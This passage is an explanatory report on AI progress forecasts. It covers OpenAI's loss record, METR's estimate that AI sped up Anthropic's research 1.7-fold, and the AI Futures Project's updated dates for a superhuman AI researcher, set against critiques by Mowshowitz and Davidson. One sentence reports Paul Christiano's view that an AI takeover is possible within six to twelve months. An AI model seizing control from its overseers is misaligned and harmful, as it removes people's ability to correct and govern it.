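The sevenfold figure is high in large part because the earlier trend was so flat. The chart in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied a backlog of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research. On gw's account, OpenAI was also catching up on training compute it could have used earlier.

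Averaging over the whole record allows for such a delay. The two slopes imply a total fall of roughly 0.19 in the four years from late 2022, or 0.047 a year. The recent pace is about 3.3 times that average, still a strong acceleration but less than half the headline figure. A backlog would also run out, so the next few models should show whether the new pace continues.

Some of the change may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

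Even a perfect measure of loss would miss much of what makes a model useful. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve there on December 4.

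OpenAI's loss record and METR's assessment only partly support each other. The capability index accelerated at Anthropic, while at OpenAI loss improved faster but two capability measures, the ECI and the MCI, show no matching break in their trends. On December 5 METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, so that better prediction doesn't translate directly into a higher score. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. For the milestone ladder, the loss record is evidence that OpenAI's base models are improving faster, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from AI rather than from better use of chips or people's earlier work.

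### A superhuman researcher in 2027

In August the AI Futures Project had reported that its timelines had barely changed. Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved them much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now think the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arriving before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

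The forecasters had many reasons for their new forecasts, but METR's report was the most important. They estimate it implies that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the model had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs.

They also calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The simpler conversion above gives a lead of about three months, matching Anthropic's pace in October to OpenBrain's in January. The estimates may differ because AI 2027's multipliers compare research speeds, and part of that speed goes into overcoming harder discoveries. Overall progress would then speed up less than the multipliers suggest, and OpenBrain would reach 1.7 later in the scenario. Both estimates put Anthropic ahead of AI 2027, although its authors had concluded in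 August that real progress was about 25% slower than the scenario.

The update forecasts the SAR in six ways:

| Method | What it extends | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
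| Uplift per ECI point | The growing benefit of each additional point | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no real help a year ago |
| Davidson's toy model | AI research feeding on itself | Sometime in 2027, if software progress can accelerate without more chips |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method shows that much of the change doesn't depend on a runaway feedback loop. AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, so if effective compute is growing about twice as fast, the SAR arrives sooner even if that pace never increases again. The two dates differ because one calculation uses a single best guess for each input and the other accounts for uncertainty.

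For the uplift-per-point method, the forecasters reason that AI's contribution must recently have grown by a larger factor with each ECI point, and they assume this factor will keep rising linearly. That seems risky over such a short period, because the forecast shifts by five months depending on how much AI was already helping in late 2025.

The earliest date comes from keeping only the old model's simulations that match METR's figure. In these simulations, AI already had better research taste in September 2026 than the simple method assumes, and in the median case its taste matched a median researcher's. The simulations also let automation speed up further progress. If they must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the SAR arrives later, because growth since May is less steep than in most of the simulations that reach 1.7.

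The six methods provide less independent support for these dates than their number suggests, because nearly all of them start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic's staff and models report about their own work. The February date also assumes that the 1.7 speed-up is correct. But when an uncertain measurement gives a result that seemed very unlikely beforehand, part of the surprise may be due to measurement error. If a forecaster thought a speed-up of 1.3 was five times as likely as 1.7, and METR's findings are twice as likely under 1.7 as under 1.3, the forecaster should still consider 1.3 two and a half times as likely. If the redacted evidence is much stronger than that, 1.7 becomes more likely, but only METR and Anthropic can judge whether it is.

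To explain why the measured acceleration was surprising under their model, Lifland and colleagues considered errors in both its inputs and its structural assumptions. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. Better AI taste may also be part of the explanation, because the filtered simulations reproduce a speed-up of 1.7 mostly by making taste better than the forecasters had assumed. The TasteVal benchmark had provided similar evidence a month earlier, though only for problems with a reliable score. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, but they think such errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

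### Lower odds and longer delays

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the change in forecasts is broadly right but that some people are overreacting. Past data are noisy, and in exponential growth a small change in the rate can shift a forecast date substantially.

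Mowshowitz also argues that METR's report should have surprised people less than it did. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters were too reluctant to believe the companies and are now correcting for that. This is fair to Anthropic's record, but METR's assessment still adds the first outside check on the company's statements about its own speed.

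Some forecasters went further than the AI Futures Project. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI turned out to be better at research and improving faster than he had thought. He considers it weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until superintelligence, a separate conclusion that these forecasts tend to combine with the first. He thinks this acceleration may or may not happen, and is less confident that it will than the AI Futures Project is.

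Part of Davidson's reasoning is that progress sped up although growth in training compute did not, which he says rules out the strictest theories of compute bottlenecks. With equal weights on labor and compute, for example, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 caps the software multiplier at 2, just below the 2.1 to 2.4 implied by METR's main estimate. Milder theories remain possible, since an elasticity of about 0.7 allows a multiplier of nearly 6, and the limit would appear only as AI approaches the upper rungs. If the true acceleration was 1.4, the software multiplier would be about 1.5 or 1.6, and even the strictest theories would remain possible. METR reported no obvious bottlenecks over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

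Cotra's labor estimate also leaves open whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a 15% gain in research effort per ECI point, or about 7% if algorithms have been improving tenfold a year. If AECI points are comparable and the whole tenfold labor uplift came with the past year's 29-point gain, each point raised labor by about 8%. That is between the two thresholds, but they apply to total research effort, which grew less than labor did. If most of the uplift came with the latest models, the recent gain in labor per point is larger than 8%.

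Mowshowitz also separates the date when an AI with a given ability exists from the date when it changes anything in the physical world. The delay could be long. An AI company can reorganize its research much faster than hospitals, courts or schools can reorganize their work, so an early SAR wouldn't show that the rest of the economy will change as quickly. The AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI requires only that the AI *could* do white-collar work, so TED-AI might arrive years before most offices use it.

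The SAR's arrival date depends on how well progress on gradable tasks carries over to open-ended research. METR's index covers only gradable tasks, and Brinsa points out that even when an experiment gives a clear result, choosing the next one can be the harder part. If AI improves more slowly at making these choices, Anthropic could keep up its doubled pace on the index while people still choose the research. The SAR has to choose research as well as the best researchers do, so it would then arrive later than a trend in benchmark scores suggests.
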